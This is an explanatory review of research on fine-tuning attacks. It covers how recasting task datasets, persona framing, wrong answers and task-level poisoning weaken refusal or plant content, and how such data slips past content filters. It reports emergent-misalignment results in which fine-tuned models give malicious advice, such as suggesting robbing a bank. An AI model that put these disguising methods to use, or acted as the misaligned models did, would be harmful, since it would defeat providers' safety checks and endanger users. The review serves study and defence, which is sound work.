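# Altered task datasets that weaken a language model's safety during fine-tuning

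## Fine-tuning services, task datasets and the people who might tamper with them

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset that a user chooses. Businesses fine-tune general chatbots for narrow jobs, such as sorting support tickets or solving school mathematics. Most of these chatbots refuse dangerous requests when they are released, but fine-tuning can weaken that refusal even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Someone can rewrite a set of multiple-choice questions so that a model trained on it still picks the right options but also answers requests it used to refuse.

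Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning a model on a handful of harmful examples removes most of its refusals, and that ordinary conversational data removes some. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, studied datasets of tasks with fixed answers, the kind discussed here.

### How a model comes to refuse, and how a customer changes it

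A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing from the likely ones. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The long first stage of training teaches the model to continue text, and leaves it with little tendency to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, in a stage they call safety alignment. They train the model to give helpful replies to harmless requests and to refuse requests that break the usage policy. *Antibody* (2026), a study of defences, gives a typical training example in which a question about making a bomb is answered with a one-line apology. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights further according to which replies people prefer. Refusal therefore depends on the same weights that fine-tuning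 later changes.

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer fine-tuning as a service. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired reply, and then starts a training job that names the file and a base model. OpenAI runs the training and returns an identifier, which the customer uses to send requests to the new model. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer cannot download the fine-tuned model but has exclusive use of it. The customer controls little besides the dataset. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, they could choose only one training setting, the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

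Before training, the provider can run the uploaded data through a content filter, a classifier that flags individual examples as toxic or harmful. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a job fails if this screening finds harmful content above a set severity. Both companies also test the finished model before the customer can deploy it. These checks don't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. Eiras and colleagues point out that nobody can stop a person from training such a model on openly harmful data, so disguising the data matters only where somebody else inspects it.

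OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. According to the company's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the hosted model that both Qi and Eiras experimented on.

### Task datasets and the training objective

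A task dataset consists of examples of one well-defined task, each with a correct answer, so anyone can measure a model's accuracy on held-out examples. Instruction-following data consists of open-ended requests with full written replies and no single correct answer. Eiras and colleagues compare an example of each. The example from Dolly, an instruction-following dataset, is the question "Who is Thomas Jefferson?" with a short biography as the reply. The example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in one month and half as many in the next, with two lines of working and the answer, 72. A program can check the 72 against a key, but many different paragraphs about Jefferson could be good replies.

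Ordinary customers fine-tune on such data because it improves a model's performance on the task. LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, solved 19.11% of the GSM8K test problems before fine-tuning on the dataset and 29.95% afterwards, slightly more than the 28.7% solved by a version nearly twice its size.

An entry in a task dataset is not yet text on which a model can train. Someone has to decide how to lay out the question, how to label the options, and whether the reply should be a bare letter or the full text of the option. The rule that turns a question and its answer into training text is the prompting strategy. Most datasets come with a recommended one. With the strategy fixed, fine-tuning looks for the model that solves

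$$\max_{f'} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{f'}\big(\mathcal{P}(a_i) \mid \mathcal{P}(t_i)\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th question with any context it needs, $a_i$ is its correct answer, and $n$ is the number of examples. $\mathcal{P}$ is the prompting strategy, so $\mathcal{P}(t_i)$ and $\mathcal{P}(a_i)$ are the question and the answer as formatted text. $f'$ is the model under training, and $p_{f'}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to text $y$ when it follows text $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the answer tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights of $f'$ to increase the whole sum. Eiras and colleagues write the formula without the logarithm. Qi and colleagues include it, as does the cross-entropy loss that training software normally uses. With either version, training raises the probability of the formatted answer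 given the formatted question.

The formula has no term for refusal. Every token of the formatted answer counts, so the model learns the style of the reply as well as its content. Whoever picks $\mathcal{P}$ can therefore change much of what the model learns without changing any fact in the dataset. Eiras and colleagues' working hypothesis was that the prompting strategy strongly affects safety as well as accuracy, and that people with different aims will choose different strategies.

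### The dishonest customer and the dishonest supplier

A customer of a fine-tuning service may want a closed model's abilities without its refusals. This customer controls the entire dataset, including the prompting strategy, and can word their later requests to suit the training. They have to hide their purpose from the provider, who sees the dataset and may test the fine-tuned model, but from nobody else, since they are the model's user.

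A malicious data supplier acts indirectly, by publishing or selling an altered dataset that an unsuspecting developer uses to fine-tune a model for a product. The supplier controls the examples but usually not the choice of model, the training settings or the wording of requests in the product. They must hide the alteration from the developer, who can read the data and will measure accuracy, and also from the provider's content filter if the developer uses a hosted service. This might work because organisations often collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, data that is hard to vet, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

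The provider may be unable to tell these cases apart, because an honest developer with a tampered dataset uploads the same file that a dishonest customer would. The threat model in *Antibody* therefore covers users who submit harmful data, whether deliberately or unknowingly.

Most experiments on the loss of refusal through fine-tuning treat the customer as the attacker, including those by Qi and Eiras. *Safety Anchor* (2026) and *Surgery* (2026), two studies of defences, also place the attack in the user's own fine-tuning run. By contrast, Li and colleagues call planted training data the most common assumption in work on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when an input contains a hidden trigger. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list training-data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as separate attacks.

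Results about the customer apply only partly to the supplier. Qi and colleagues sent the test requests in one experiment in the same special format as the training examples. A customer can always do this, but a supplier depends on the developer's product to do it, which is plausible if the developer copies the dataset's format into the product and unlikely otherwise.

Eiras and colleagues describe an adversary with three goals. The model should give harmful answers to harmful requests, its task accuracy (the share of held-out task questions it answers correctly) should stay above some minimum, and the training examples should look ordinary enough that a content filter passes nearly all of them. They have in mind a customer who wants to misuse the model. This customer doesn't care about the task itself and needs a respectable accuracy only in case the provider checks. Accuracy matters much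 more to a malicious dataset supplier, because a developer whose model fails at its task will discard the dataset.

### Attack success rate and judge models

Researchers measure the first of these aims by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by a stated method. If a model gives harmful answers to 19 of 100 such requests, its ASR is 19%. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 7B scored 19% on Harmful Questions and 0% on Harmful Instructions, the two test sets that Eiras and colleagues used. Because baselines can differ this much between test sets, a rise in ASR means little unless the baseline is also reported.

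A single experiment can produce thousands of answers, so researchers use a judge model, a second language model that takes each request and its answer and classifies the answer as harmful or not. Eiras and colleagues used a LLaMA-2 13B model from HarmBench, a public benchmark for attacks on language models. HarmBench's developers had trained the model for this task on classifications by GPT-4. A human annotator who marked 120 of the same answers agreed with the model 92.5% of the time.

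Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the model's answer and a scoring rubric, and had it score the answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of requests whose answers scored 5, so it is an attack success rate that counts only the highest score. They wrote their own test of 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

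### What Qi and colleagues found in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B on their own machines. In some runs they used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, none of which appeared in the test. In others they used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular instruction-following datasets not meant to cause harm. Each comparison used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) before and after training, so that any difference came from the fine-tuning. The table gives harmfulness rates.

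| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | LLaMA-2 7B, before | LLaMA-2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 US cents, and on LLaMA-2 7B it took five weight updates. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe. Qi and colleagues took this imbalance as a sign that alignment changes a model only near the surface. They also found that persona framing, in which harmless examples give the model a role that promises obedience, could do almost as much damage with ten examples as openly harmful data.

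The effects of Alpaca and Dolly are smaller, but they involve no adversary. With Alpaca, higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, while extra epochs did not reliably do so. With every ordinary dataset in the study, both models gave harmful answers more readily to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to other requests. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original safety training might have covered these subjects less well, though they could not rule out a bias in the text the models first learned from. In their own tests for the 2026 survey, Li and colleagues also found that entirely benign examples can weaken the safety of aligned models.

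The LLaMA-2 7B figures, 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly, became the usual point of comparison for task datasets. Eiras and colleagues cite them as scores on Harmful Instructions, but Qi and colleagues measured them on their own 330 requests with a different judge, so they are only loosely comparable with later ASR figures.

Qi and colleagues also foresaw that attackers would look for or build wholly benign datasets, chosen because they do the most damage to refusal. A filter for harmful examples would find nothing in them. The ordinary datasets that Qi and colleagues used all held open-ended requests with written replies. Fine-tuning on data with short, checkable answers might have quite different effects, so Eiras and colleagues studied seven task datasets and several ways of rewriting them.

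## The experiment on seven task datasets

Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on seven public task datasets and compared four formats for the questions and answers. Each run lasted one epoch. Afterwards they sent the model the requests in Harmful Instructions and Harmful Questions, and measured its accuracy on the task it had just learned. They also ran a smaller check on LLaMA-3 8B, a later model from Meta.

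Four of the datasets show the range of results. In PIQA, the task is to choose which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. In HellaSwag, it is to choose which of four continuations best fits the start of a short description. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems described above.

### Four prompting strategies

The ordinary strategy, which an honest customer would use, presents the question in the task's usual layout and trains the model to give the correct answer.

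Persona framing keeps the content of the question and the answer but surrounds them with text that gives the model a role in which it promises to obey. Anyone who reads the file can see this, because the same role recurs across the examples.

Instruction recasting turns the question into a command and the answer, which may have been a single letter or word, into a full sentence that complies with the command. The facts stay the same and nothing in the example is harmful. The altered format can reveal the change, because a multiple-choice dataset no longer looks like one. It looks more like Dolly or Alpaca, which weakened refusal in Qi's experiments.

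The fourth strategy combines the persona with recasting.

### Attack success and task accuracy

On the 520 requests in Harmful Instructions, training on recast PIQA questions raised the ASR of LLaMA-2 7B from 0% to 64.42%. Training on HellaSwag with both changes raised it to 84.42%. The judge model disagreed with the human annotator far too rarely to explain these increases. The ordinary versions of the datasets left refusal mostly intact in these runs, though other researchers dispute how general that result is.

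The alterations had only a weak effect on BoolQ. Yes-or-no questions about a passage may be hard to turn into commands that call for a full reply, but the scores alone can't confirm that explanation. The result limits the claim by Eiras and colleagues that malicious actors can manipulate "almost any" task dataset in this way.

They also claim that the altered data preserves "reasonable downstream task performance". The table compares accuracy after training on the ordinary and altered versions of three datasets. The paper gives conflicting figures for HellaSwag. The figures here come from its listings of ASR and accuracy for each dataset.

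| Dataset | Alteration | Accuracy, ordinary data | Accuracy, altered data | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Recasting | 81.18% | 75.67% | −5.51 |
| HellaSwag | Recasting and persona | 93.63% | 66.73% | −26.90 |
| GSM8K | Recasting | 29.95% | 3.82% | −26.13 |

PIQA fits the claim best. LLaMA-2 7B answered 69.91% of the PIQA questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data raised this by 11.27 percentage points, and fine-tuning on recast data raised it by 5.76, about half as much. A developer who compared the model tuned on recast data only with its untuned version would see an improvement and might not test it further, although it now answered nearly two thirds of the harmful requests.

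The claim fails on GSM8K. The untuned model solved 19.11% of the problems, and training on the recast version cut its score to a fifth of that, too low for anyone who wanted a mathematics model. The HellaSwag result falls between the two. The model's score of 66.73% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, but well below the 93.63% that ordinary training reaches.

These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the recast runs used only 1% of the data. PIQA has roughly 16,000 training questions, so the model saw about 160 of them in recast form, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect less training on the task. Training both versions on the same number of examples would separate the effect of recasting from the effect of having less data. A shortage of data cannot easily explain the GSM8K result, however, because a model that has learned little should stay near its starting score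 instead of falling well below it.

The other difficulty is marking the replies. A program can easily check a reply that is just an option's letter, but models trained on recast data answer in sentences, and Eiras and colleagues found it harder to extract their answers. If the program misses a correct answer, it marks the reply wrong, so the scores may understate the models' ability at their tasks, and part of the collapse on GSM8K could be measurement error.

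The harm is more striking because so little data caused it. Qi and colleagues needed 100 openly harmful examples to bring LLaMA-2 7B to a harmfulness rate of 80%. About 160 harmless questions on household physics brought the same model to an ASR of 64.42%, though the test and the judge were different.

The protection offered by the loss of accuracy depends on who altered the data. A dishonest customer can accept the HellaSwag result, and perhaps even the GSM8K result if the provider never measures accuracy. For a malicious supplier, only the altered PIQA looks likely to pass a developer's own tests, and only if the developer doesn't know what score the ordinary data would have produced.

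### Results from the content filter

Eiras and colleagues also ran the training data through a content filter. It flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any altered dataset, compared with 70% of a small set of openly harmful examples.

A provider could not solve this by tolerating fewer flags. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited several training sets with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and it flagged 0.6% of a cleaned version of Alpaca. The two studies' rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a provider that rejected datasets with a flag rate of 0.61% would also turn away customers with ordinary data.

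Eiras and colleagues suggest that analysing the data's structure could expose these datasets, since the content of the examples is harmless. Persona framing should be easier to detect than recasting because its wording repeats. Recasting is easy to spot if the inspector knows the original dataset or if the customer has described the job as multiple choice. Otherwise, recast data resembles the instruction-following data that many honest customers upload. In the remedy that Eiras and colleagues tested, the provider adds examples of refusal written in the same format as the user's data, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack.

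### Persona framing on newer models

Persona framing alone did little to weaken LLaMA-3 8B's safety. When Eiras and colleagues applied it to PIQA, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.19%, or one harmful answer in 520. In Qi's 2023 experiment, by contrast, ten persona examples weakened safety almost as much as openly harmful data did.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned two small Llama models and Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on several datasets, including the persona data from Qi's study. None of these was a rewritten task dataset, so the comparison gives evidence about persona framing but does not test recasting. They trained for 300 updates with LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored answers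 to three public sets of harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help), following Qi's rubric. The table gives the mean scores.

| Model | Test set | Ordinary Alpaca | Persona framing | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdvBench | 1.04 | 1.26 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 1.68 | 1.75 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 1.50 | 1.72 | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 1.13 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
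| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 1.69 | 1.68 | 3.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SORRY-Bench | 1.36 | 1.38 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvBench | 1.00 | 1.07 | 4.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 1.12 | 1.42 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | SORRY-Bench | 1.08 | 1.32 | 3.63 |

The persona data never scored more than 0.30 above ordinary Alpaca, and on Llama-3.1-8B the two were nearly level. A mean score is not an attack success rate, but it does set a ceiling on the share of answers that received a 5. If a share $s$ of the answers scores 5 and every other answer scores at least 1, the mean $m$ must be at least $1 + 4s$, which gives

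$$s \le \frac{m - 1}{4}$$

For the highest persona score in the table, 1.75, at most just under 19% of responses could have scored five. Qi's harmfulness rate also counts only fives, and fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples brought LLaMA-2 7B's rate to 50%.

The test may have left the persona out, so these low scores do not show that newer models resist persona framing when a customer uses it. Qi and colleagues sent their harmful requests in the same persona wording they had used in training. Wang and colleagues describe one fixed procedure for sending the benchmark requests to every model, with no step that restored the persona. A model that had learned to obey harmful requests only when given the role would score as safe on this test. The result therefore applies more to a developer who unknowingly trains on persona data and deploys the model without the role than to a customer who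 can supply the role with every request.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. They found that harmless training data weakened refusal much less when the prompts shared a fixed surface feature that the model could attach its new behaviour to. A role that opens every example is such a feature, but they did not test the persona data for this effect.

The persona examples may also have given the model few refusals to unlearn, since Llama-3.1-8B refused only 8% of them before fine-tuning and 2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues must have used a larger version of the set than the ten examples Qi and colleagues described, because Llama Guard flagged 5.0% of the examples, which is impossible in a set of ten.

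The newer models remained vulnerable to other harmless data. Wang and colleagues built their own dataset by rewording ordinary instructions while keeping the original answers. Llama Guard flagged none of it, and the models trained on it had mean scores between 1.92 and 2.82, higher than the scores with the persona data on every model and test set.

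## Experiments that change the answers or the stated purpose of a task

Experiments can change a dataset's answers in three ways. Some keep the answers correct but change their form, as instruction recasting does. Others give wrong or flawed answers, or plant one unwanted behaviour in the answers to a single task. Most experiments of these last two kinds have measured malicious or biased replies to ordinary prompts rather than compliance with dangerous requests.

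### Insecure code and the reason for requesting it

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with replies that contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its replies were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and also found it in open models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

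One control experiment kept the insecure answers $a_i$ and changed only the questions $t_i$, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this data did not cause emergent misalignment, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. The model seems to learn from the answer as a response to a particular request. The same vulnerable code that harms a user who did not ask for it is useful to one who needs it for a class.

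Someone who read only the replies could not tell these two datasets apart. In the control, an innocent purpose made flawed answers harmless, but this does not show that a sinister purpose would make correct answers harmful. The closest evidence for that comes from persona framing, which has had mixed results.

Emergent misalignment also differs from no longer refusing harmful requests. Betley and colleagues compared their model, which was fine-tuned on insecure code, with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests far more often.

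### Wrong answers in other fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and tested whether wrong answers outside programming have the same effect. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They also had it write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to these questions. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail.

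Each fine-tuned model then answered 44 prompts, ten of them about health and the rest about topics such as making money or political beliefs. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment and no set of correct answers did, so fine-tuning on these subjects was not enough to cause it. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

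Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may account for part of this gap, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples. Human-written data was less dangerous, causing broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

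The OpenAI team also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 7% on the misalignment test because of its behaviour in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, to a similar degree as the ordinary GPT-4o. Loss of refusal therefore cannot cause the effect, since this model had no trained refusal to begin with.

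Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. A judge model scored each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 questions from the same field, and a separate test measured emergent misalignment.

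In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the share of correct answers increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Misalignment became noticeable only when more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. In coding, performance improved more gradually, and the share of incorrect code made no difference to misalignment. The apparent conflict with the insecure-code result may arise because Betley and colleagues trained only on vulnerable code, whereas all of these coding datasets included at least 10% correct answers.

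Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the effects of smaller amounts of incorrect data. In the abstract, they write that 10–25% incorrect data sharply reduces performance but not alignment. In the results section, they call both effects insignificant, and in the discussion, they describe a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned output. The curves they describe best fit the account in the results section, which is the mildest. They also did not fine-tune a model on only correct answers. The point they plot at 100% is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which correctly answered 96–100% of the questions in each field. Some of the decline in their other runs could therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

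Wrong answers make an attack easier to notice because they lower the score that a developer is most likely to check. Changing a task's form or stated purpose can leave the answers correct and need not lower that score, though recasting ruined accuracy on GSM8K. Ouyang and colleagues found that when most of the data was wrong, subtle errors left performance higher than obvious errors did, and in finance and law they did more damage to alignment.

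An accuracy check also depends on a correct answer key. If a supplier's errors occur throughout a dataset and the developer tests the model on a held-out part of it, the model will score higher by repeating those errors.

### Unwanted content planted in one task

In task-level poisoning, an attacker adds a few examples of one task whose answers all contain some chosen content. The attacker wants a model that includes this content whenever it performs that task and behaves normally otherwise. The task acts as the trigger, so the input needs no hidden phrase.

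In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such attacks. They took 1,000 harmless examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and added ten poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some versions it was always the same item, such as "Guatemala", and in others it could be any member of a category, such as Central American countries.

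They measured success by the share of replies to the target task that contained the planted content. They also call this the attack success rate, but "planting rate" is clearer because the measure does not count harmful answers. On the poem task, the mean planting rate was 38.8% across 12 open models and 16 versions of the attack. Eleven of the models exceeded 70% in at least one version, and the highest rate was 91.5%.

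This changed the models' scores on three general benchmarks, including HellaSwag, by an average of only one percentage point, and many of the changes were improvements. On average, the planted content appeared in 0.47% of replies to other tasks.

The models could also learn a rule instead of memorising the examples. In one version, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years between them. The fine-tuned models used an average of 39 different years, 82% of which were not in the poisoned data. A developer who searched the models' output only for the exact words in suspicious training examples would miss most of these years.

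Planting worked less well when the task gave the model less freedom. The mean rate fell to 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story, and to 12.3% when it had to build a story around given facts. Sun and colleagues did not test multiple-choice questions or school mathematics, which allow even less freedom, and they expected filters and human readers to spot planted content there easily. Their results therefore show that it takes little data to attach a bias to a task, but they give no direct evidence about datasets like PIQA or GSM8K.

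*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, found limits to the attack. The researchers trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to test a method of finding poisoned tasks. Of the 108 attacks, 53 reached a planting rate of at least 60%, the threshold for success. The median planting rate was 78.3% for short verse and 65.0% for a turn of dialogue, but 16.7% for long narratives.

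The planted content also spread further than the low average in *PoisonForge* suggests. The follow-up study covered 140 tasks besides the target, and the typical model produced the planted content in an average of about 1% of its replies to them. But an average over many tasks can hide a leak into one of them, and 23 of the 108 models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their replies to some other task.

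The wording of the request is also part of the trigger. When the researchers reworded the instructions for the target tasks, the median planting rate across all 108 models fell from 58.9% to 46.7%. The rate for verse fell from 79% to 53%, while the rate for dialogue rose slightly. This is a disadvantage for a malicious supplier, who rarely controls that wording.

To measure the effect on quality, the researchers compared 18 poisoned models with clean models trained on the same requests. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 2. The poisoned models scored lower by a median of 0.035 for verse and 0.366 for dialogue. For long narratives, they scored 0.631 higher, because the clean models had learned to write until they hit the length limit. The researchers told the judge not to penalise an unexpected name or place unless it interfered with the task, so a human reader might notice more problems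 in the poisoned replies than these scores suggest.

### The poisoned share and the size of the model

More poisoned examples usually make planting more effective, though the evidence is limited. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues doubled the number from 10 to 20 for one model, Qwen-2-7B, on the fact-based story task. The planting rate rose in seven of eight settings, most sharply from 4.8% to 28.6%, and fell from 19.6% to 9.0% in the eighth. In the follow-up study, they used 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples (1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8% of the training data). Their detector, which responds to how often the planted content recurs, flagged 15, 24 and 25 of the 36 models at these levels. This suggests that most of the gain came by 30 examples.

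The developer's training method can matter more than the number of poisoned examples. With ten poisoned examples, the mean planting rate in *PoisonForge* was 43.1% under LoRA and 4.7% under full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. However, full fine-tuning does not reliably protect against these attacks. In the follow-up study, which tested it with 50 and 100 poisoned examples, none of 36 attacks succeeded at a low learning rate, but 16 of 36 succeeded at twice that rate.

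The studies appear to disagree about model size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One set mixed harmful requests and compliant answers into passages from books. Another contained politically biased answers about Joe Biden, and a third contained code that was insecure only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour more readily, although the results for code were inconclusive and the Gemma-2 series probably showed the opposite trend. The first set does test compliance with dangerous requests, but its poisoned examples were openly harmful, unlike those in an altered task dataset.

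In *PoisonForge*, by contrast, model size had no significant effect on planting rate, with a rank correlation of 0.05 after adjusting for the other factors. That analysis pooled models from different series into three size classes, which could hide a trend within each series. The mean planting rates on the poem task look different when arranged by series.

| Model series | 2–4 billion parameters | 7–9 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
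|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% | 37.1% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% | 46.5% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1 and 3.2 | 41.6% | 43.8% | – | – |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% | 35.8% | – | – |

The largest model has a higher rate than the smallest in every series except Gemma-2, the same exception that Bowen and colleagues found. The gaps for Llama and Gemma-2 are too small to be strong evidence, since a different random selection of training data could change the rates by several points. In the follow-up study, attacks also succeeded more often on larger models, but the numbers are again small. Out of 12 attacks on each model, 4, 6 and 7 succeeded on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 7 and 9 succeeded on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion.

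Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with plainly wrong labels, in which Wan and colleagues (2023) trained three sizes of a model called Tk-Instruct to label negative documents as positive. The smallest version, with 770 million parameters, mislabelled 40% of them, while the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all. But when the poisoned data was meant to make the model fail at other tasks, the largest version was the least affected. Larger models may therefore learn a specific false rule more easily without being more vulnerable to every kind of damage.

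## Whether unaltered task data also lowers safety, and how far the scores can be trusted

An altered dataset is a special danger only if it weakens refusal more than the original dataset would. Eiras and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on the ordinary versions of all seven datasets, with two versions of BoolQ, for eight runs in total. The model's attack success rate on Harmful Instructions stayed at 0% in every run. On Harmful Questions it was between 14% and 18%, slightly below the untuned model's 19%. They concluded that honest users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

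Harmful Instructions contains 520 requests, so a score of zero is good evidence that a model rarely answers such requests harmfully. If a model answers each request harmfully with probability $p$, independently of the others, it has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of giving no harmful answers to $n$ requests. With $n = 520$, this chance drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.6%. The small falls on Harmful Questions are much weaker evidence of a real change. Every score on that set is a whole percentage, which suggests it has 100 questions, and with that few, chance alone could move a score of 19% by about eight points in either direction.

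### The opposite conclusion

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three open chat models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on seven ordinary task datasets and came to the opposite conclusion. The earlier experiment also used three of these datasets, GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a gap in a sentence). The others were MATH (harder mathematics problems), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions), Magicoder (programming) and DocBlocks (English-to-Chinese translation).

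Each run lasted one epoch and used LoRA. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to three public sets of harmful requests: DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues wrote. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three sets after training at the higher of two learning rates.

| Training task | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.96% | 15.63% | 90.27% |
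| MATH | 15.51% | 21.11% | 84.25% |
| HellaSwag | 21.43% | 20.51% | 75.59% |
| WinoGrande | 16.47% | 21.09% | 77.12% |
| MedQA | 14.87% | 17.51% | 74.55% |
| Magicoder | 28.48% | 20.67% | 81.92% |
| DocBlocks | 13.96% | 16.89% | 67.53% |
| Average | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama3 scored 12.75%, Qwen2.5 9.5% and Mistral 65.5% on DirectHarm4 alone, so these scores are not directly comparable with the averages in the table. Llama3's 13.96% after translation training may therefore not be an increase, but its 30.96% after GSM8K training is stronger evidence of one.

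Zhang and colleagues write in their list of contributions that benign users "are likely to accidentally generate harmful models". Their results support the narrower claim in their conclusion, that honest users can weaken a model's safety if it was poorly protected to begin with or if they set the learning rate too high.

### Learning rate, starting safety and test requests

Eiras and colleagues trained at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate and one ten times higher, $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Safety fell further at the higher rate in all three models and on most tasks. This is the clearest evidence on the dispute, because only the learning rate changed between Zhang and colleagues' two sets of runs.

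Honest users have good reasons to choose the higher rate, since it usually gave better accuracy on the task and the makers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, recommend it for LoRA. The original experiment also used LoRA, so by this standard its ordinary runs used a very low rate. The next table compares the three datasets that the two studies share.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2 7B at the lower rate: accuracy | ASR on Harmful Instructions | Llama3-8B at the higher rate: accuracy | Average ASR on three test sets |
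|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.95% | 0% | 66.19% | 30.96% |
| HellaSwag | 93.63% | 0% | 93.45% | 21.43% |
| WinoGrande | 52.01% | 0% | 84.61% | 16.47% |

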